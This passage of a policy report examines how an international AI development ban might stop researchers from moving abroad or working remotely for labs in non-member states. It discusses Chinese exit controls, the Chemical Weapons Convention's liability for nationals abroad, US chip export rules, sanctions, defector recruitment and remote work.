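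Because of the case, anyone thinking of investing in emigrants now also has to consider that a government may cancel the deal even after the company has moved. Under an AI ban, this risk might make private companies reluctant to hire a team that had left a member state. It would matter less to a government that wanted the team for its own programme and didn't care about resale value.

### Whether people leave earlier instead

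Bloomberg predicted in May that the controls might force engineers with global ambitions to choose between staying at home and going abroad earlier in their careers. An engineer who expects to be put on the list once she becomes important can avoid it by leaving before then. An engineer already abroad can avoid it by not returning. She has another reason to stay away if she has broken Chinese law overseas in a way that endangers national security, because that type of exit ban, under Article 4, starts on the day she returns.

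Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, also doubts that compulsion is the best way to keep people, saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" (Nusca 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). But neither Ma nor Bloomberg gave figures.

There are no good data yet on the approval rule's effect. The 30-to-1 imbalance that The Straits Times reported is for 2025, before the rule. Liu's article on researchers returning to China appeared eight days after Bloomberg's, so those researchers had presumably decided to return before they heard of the rule.

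The remaining evidence concerns the general public. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes a Beijing resident whose colleagues were discussing whether to get new passports before 15 September. An immigration agency reported many more enquiries about New Zealand, though New Zealand had just expanded a visa for wealthy investors. People may also have been anxious for reasons unrelated to AI. China doesn't publish a total for exit bans, but the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing them in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier.

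Li, a Singapore analyst, expects students and mid-career engineers to move less. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li warns that "what stops moving is the tacit layer" of know-how. Li and Bloomberg could both be right if more young engineers want to leave but fewer can get a foreign visa.

An approval list could keep more senior researchers in the country and still increase the total number of people who leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of 400 senior researchers would emigrate each year, which is 20 people, and that the list cuts this to two. If the prospect of being listed also persuades an extra 1 percent of 2,000 new graduates to start their careers abroad, that adds 20 departures, and the total rises from 20 to 22. The list would still help the government protect secrets, because graduates don't know any company's unpublished methods,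 but it would shrink the country's supply of future scientists.

Early departures should matter less once a ban has begun, because frontier training would have stopped at home and a graduate who left could not take new methods with her. The danger would be greatest just before the controls began, so the length of the warning matters. China's regulation came into force 46 days after publication, and the approval list apparently came with no public warning.

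Many governments would also find it hard to copy the list, because Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives people the right to leave any country, including their own. Any restrictions on that right must be lawful and necessary for purposes such as national security.

Researchers could measure the effect of the controls by comparing AI and chemistry graduates of the same leading Chinese universities. If the share who took a first job or doctoral place abroad rose faster among AI graduates than among chemistry graduates after May 2026, the controls would be a likely cause. American visa rules have also changed, but they should affect both groups similarly.

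### Laws that follow a person abroad

Exit controls don't affect researchers who have already left. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes such people liable under their home country's law.

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids member states to develop, produce or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else do so. Article VII requires each member to make these prohibitions criminal law for everyone on its territory and for its own nationals wherever they are. A French chemist who made nerve gas in a country outside the convention would therefore be committing a crime under French law, even if the work was legal where she did it. Members must also help one another with legal proceedings.

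An AI ban with a similar clause would be much stronger if China and the United States both joined. Chinese law would still apply to a Chinese citizen who left a laboratory in San Francisco for one in Riyadh, even if American law no longer did.

A researcher who moves to a state outside the ban would be hard to catch. If she never visits a member state, her expected penalty is close to zero, because the host state would have little reason to hand over someone it had recruited.

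Some people travel even when their government forbids it. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer living in Singapore, spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea in April 2019 after the US State Department had refused him permission. The FBI arrested him at Los Angeles airport that November. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate sanctions, and in 2022 a court sentenced him to 63 months in prison. Prosecutors said he had looked into buying another citizenship. If he had bought one before the conference and stayed out of the United States, they might never have had a case.

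### Americans in Chinese chipmaking

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China. "US persons" covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, and anyone in the United States. Even servicing a machine could count as support. Individuals who violate export controls can face up to 20 years in prison.

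Some people stopped work almost at once. American equipment suppliers withdrew engineers from the factories of YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker, and the Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked American staff in core technical posts to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 Americans in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They all had to consider whether their jobs were legal.

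Social media posts falsely claimed that every American in the Chinese industry had resigned overnight. Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC and then an American citizen, stayed on as its chairman. AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese national. Nobody seems to have published a full count of how many people resigned, stayed with a licence or a change of duties, or gave up American citizenship, so neither YMTC's staff nor Yin can be assumed to be typical.

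The difference between them makes sense, though, because an engineer employed by an American supplier could return to another post at the same company, while Yin's career and much of his wealth were in China, and changing citizenship let him keep both. A similar rule for AI would probably work better on the engineers a foreign laboratory had hired than on its few leaders.

A rule that applies only to US persons would also miss many foreign researchers. Someone in California on a temporary work visa counts as a US person only while she is in the country, so the rule would no longer cover her if she flew home to a state outside the ban. A government could fill part of this gap by controlling the knowledge instead. American export law already restricts people of any nationality from passing controlled American technology from one foreign country to another. But proving that she had used her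 old employer's methods would be harder than proving where she worked.

The rule did not stop Chinese chipmaking. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made chip well beyond the threshold for the American licence requirement. Chinese companies had plenty of their own engineers and equipment they had already bought. Losing foreign staff might be much harder for a state with few AI researchers of its own.

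### Persuading host states to join

If every capable state joined and obeyed a ban, a restricted expert would have nowhere useful to go. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could come close to this. The council they propose to govern the agreement would start with those two countries and could later admit others with significant power or particular influence over AI development. A seat might attract a state such as the United Arab Emirates, which could otherwise see the ban as a way for two rich countries to protect their lead. But Scher and colleagues want the council to be small so that it can act quickly, which would leave only a few seats to offer.

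Proposed measures against states that still refuse include export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt development. Chip controls affect recruitment most directly because they reduce what a host can offer researchers besides money. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres shows that these controls can cover rented chips too.

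The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some support for MIRI's optimism. It has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. But most countries gave up little by joining, since they had no chemical weapons and little interest in acquiring them. A country outside an AI ban could gain wealth as well as military power from advanced AI, and its potential gains would grow as more of its competitors stopped development.

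Pressure can also produce members who don't intend to comply. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes, and declared a stockpile for destruction. International investigators later concluded that its forces had used chemical weapons several times after joining. A state that joined an AI ban without intending to comply would stop advertising for researchers, and inspectors could ask to see its data centres. But it might regain access to chips, and it would have a respectable reason to invite foreign AI experts, such as a hospital project.

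Sanctions can apply to people who help a host state as well as to the state. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, UN Security Council Resolution 1718 required all states to prevent their nationals from giving North Korea technical training or advice for its nuclear and missile programmes. North Korea still carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017. The sanctions may have slowed it, but a ban that had to hold for ten years could not rely on sanctions alone.

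Sanctions may also work too slowly. In the worked case two sections ago, a host with a hundred recruits and useful small experiments needed about six years to build a forbidden model. Sanctions that took eight years to change its government's mind would come too late, unless chip controls had slowed the work.

### Recruiting from the host's laboratories

Members of a ban could also hire people away from a foreign programme. The United States reportedly tried this with Iran. In December 2007 the Los Angeles Times reported that the CIA had started a secret effort about two years earlier, known as "the Brain Drain", to persuade Iranian nuclear scientists and military officers to defect. It aimed both to gain information and to deprive the programme of key people. Officials told the newspaper that fewer than six well-placed Iranians had defected, and that none could give a comprehensive account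 of the nuclear programme.

The journalist Daniel Golden reported that the CIA had staged scientific conferences abroad so its officers could approach Iranian scientists away from their guards. If Chinese officials fear similar approaches, a rule requiring approval to attend foreign conferences makes sense even for researchers who don't plan to emigrate.

In the best-known case, Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and reappeared in the United States. He said American agents had kidnapped him, while American officials said he had come willingly and that the CIA had paid him $5 million. His family had stayed in Iran, and he returned there in July 2010. Iran executed him in 2016. Whichever account is true, the case suggests that money is not enough to keep a defector whose family remains within the host state's reach.

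MIRI's offer of asylum and family protection to informers would be easiest to accept for a researcher who had emigrated recently and whose relatives still lived in a member state. It would be much harder for a local engineer whose children needed the host state's permission to travel abroad. Controls on relatives can therefore help a host state deter informers, as well as help other states enforce a ban.

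Recruiting from the host would reverse the bidding problem described in the previous section. If a host has gathered 20 critical researchers in one laboratory and five lead the work, members could offer each of the five $50 million, or $250 million in total. The host would then have to guess whom to pay more. But buying researchers back would reward them for leaving, and some might go abroad in the hope of such an offer. Members could reduce this risk by offering most returners immunity and a modest job, and reserving large rewards for evidence about the programme.

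### Tools for remote work

A researcher who works remotely from her home country for a foreign laboratory does not need a passport. The table compares how the tools would affect her and someone who emigrates.

| Tool | Someone who emigrates | Someone who works remotely from a member state |
|---|---|---|
| Exit approval or a held passport | Can stop her before she goes | No effect |
| Liability for nationals abroad | Deters her if she wants to travel or return | Not needed; ordinary criminal law applies |
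| A rule on "US persons" | Applies while she keeps her citizenship or residence | Applies to anyone in the United States |
| Visa bans | Make it harder to visit members | Little effect |
| Financial sanctions | Make foreign pay harder to use | Can block her wages |
| Denying chips to the host | Limits what she can build | Limits her equally, if she uses the host's chips |
| Asylum and rewards for informers | Help if she can get out | Rewards help; she needs no asylum |

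A law can apply to remote work if it covers the transfer of knowledge. Song and Guan advise Chinese companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad. If so, an engineer in Hangzhou could break the export rules by making calls from her desk, and Article 4 could then stop her from leaving the country. The exit ban would punish her but would not by itself stop the calls.

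The main problem is detecting remote work for foreign laboratories. North Korea has placed programmers in remote jobs at American companies under false identities, despite some of the strictest sanctions in the world. A foreign AI laboratory could hire through a front company and pay in cryptocurrency. Inspectors might notice large training runs on monitored chips, but not a few hours of advice each month about why someone else's run had failed.

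Exit controls could therefore lead some would-be emigrants to advise foreign laboratories remotely. A laboratory would get less from a remote adviser than from someone working beside its engineers every day. But a well-known researcher who keeps her permitted job and advises a foreign laboratory in the evenings may be harder to detect than one who emigrates, whose colleagues would soon notice her absence.
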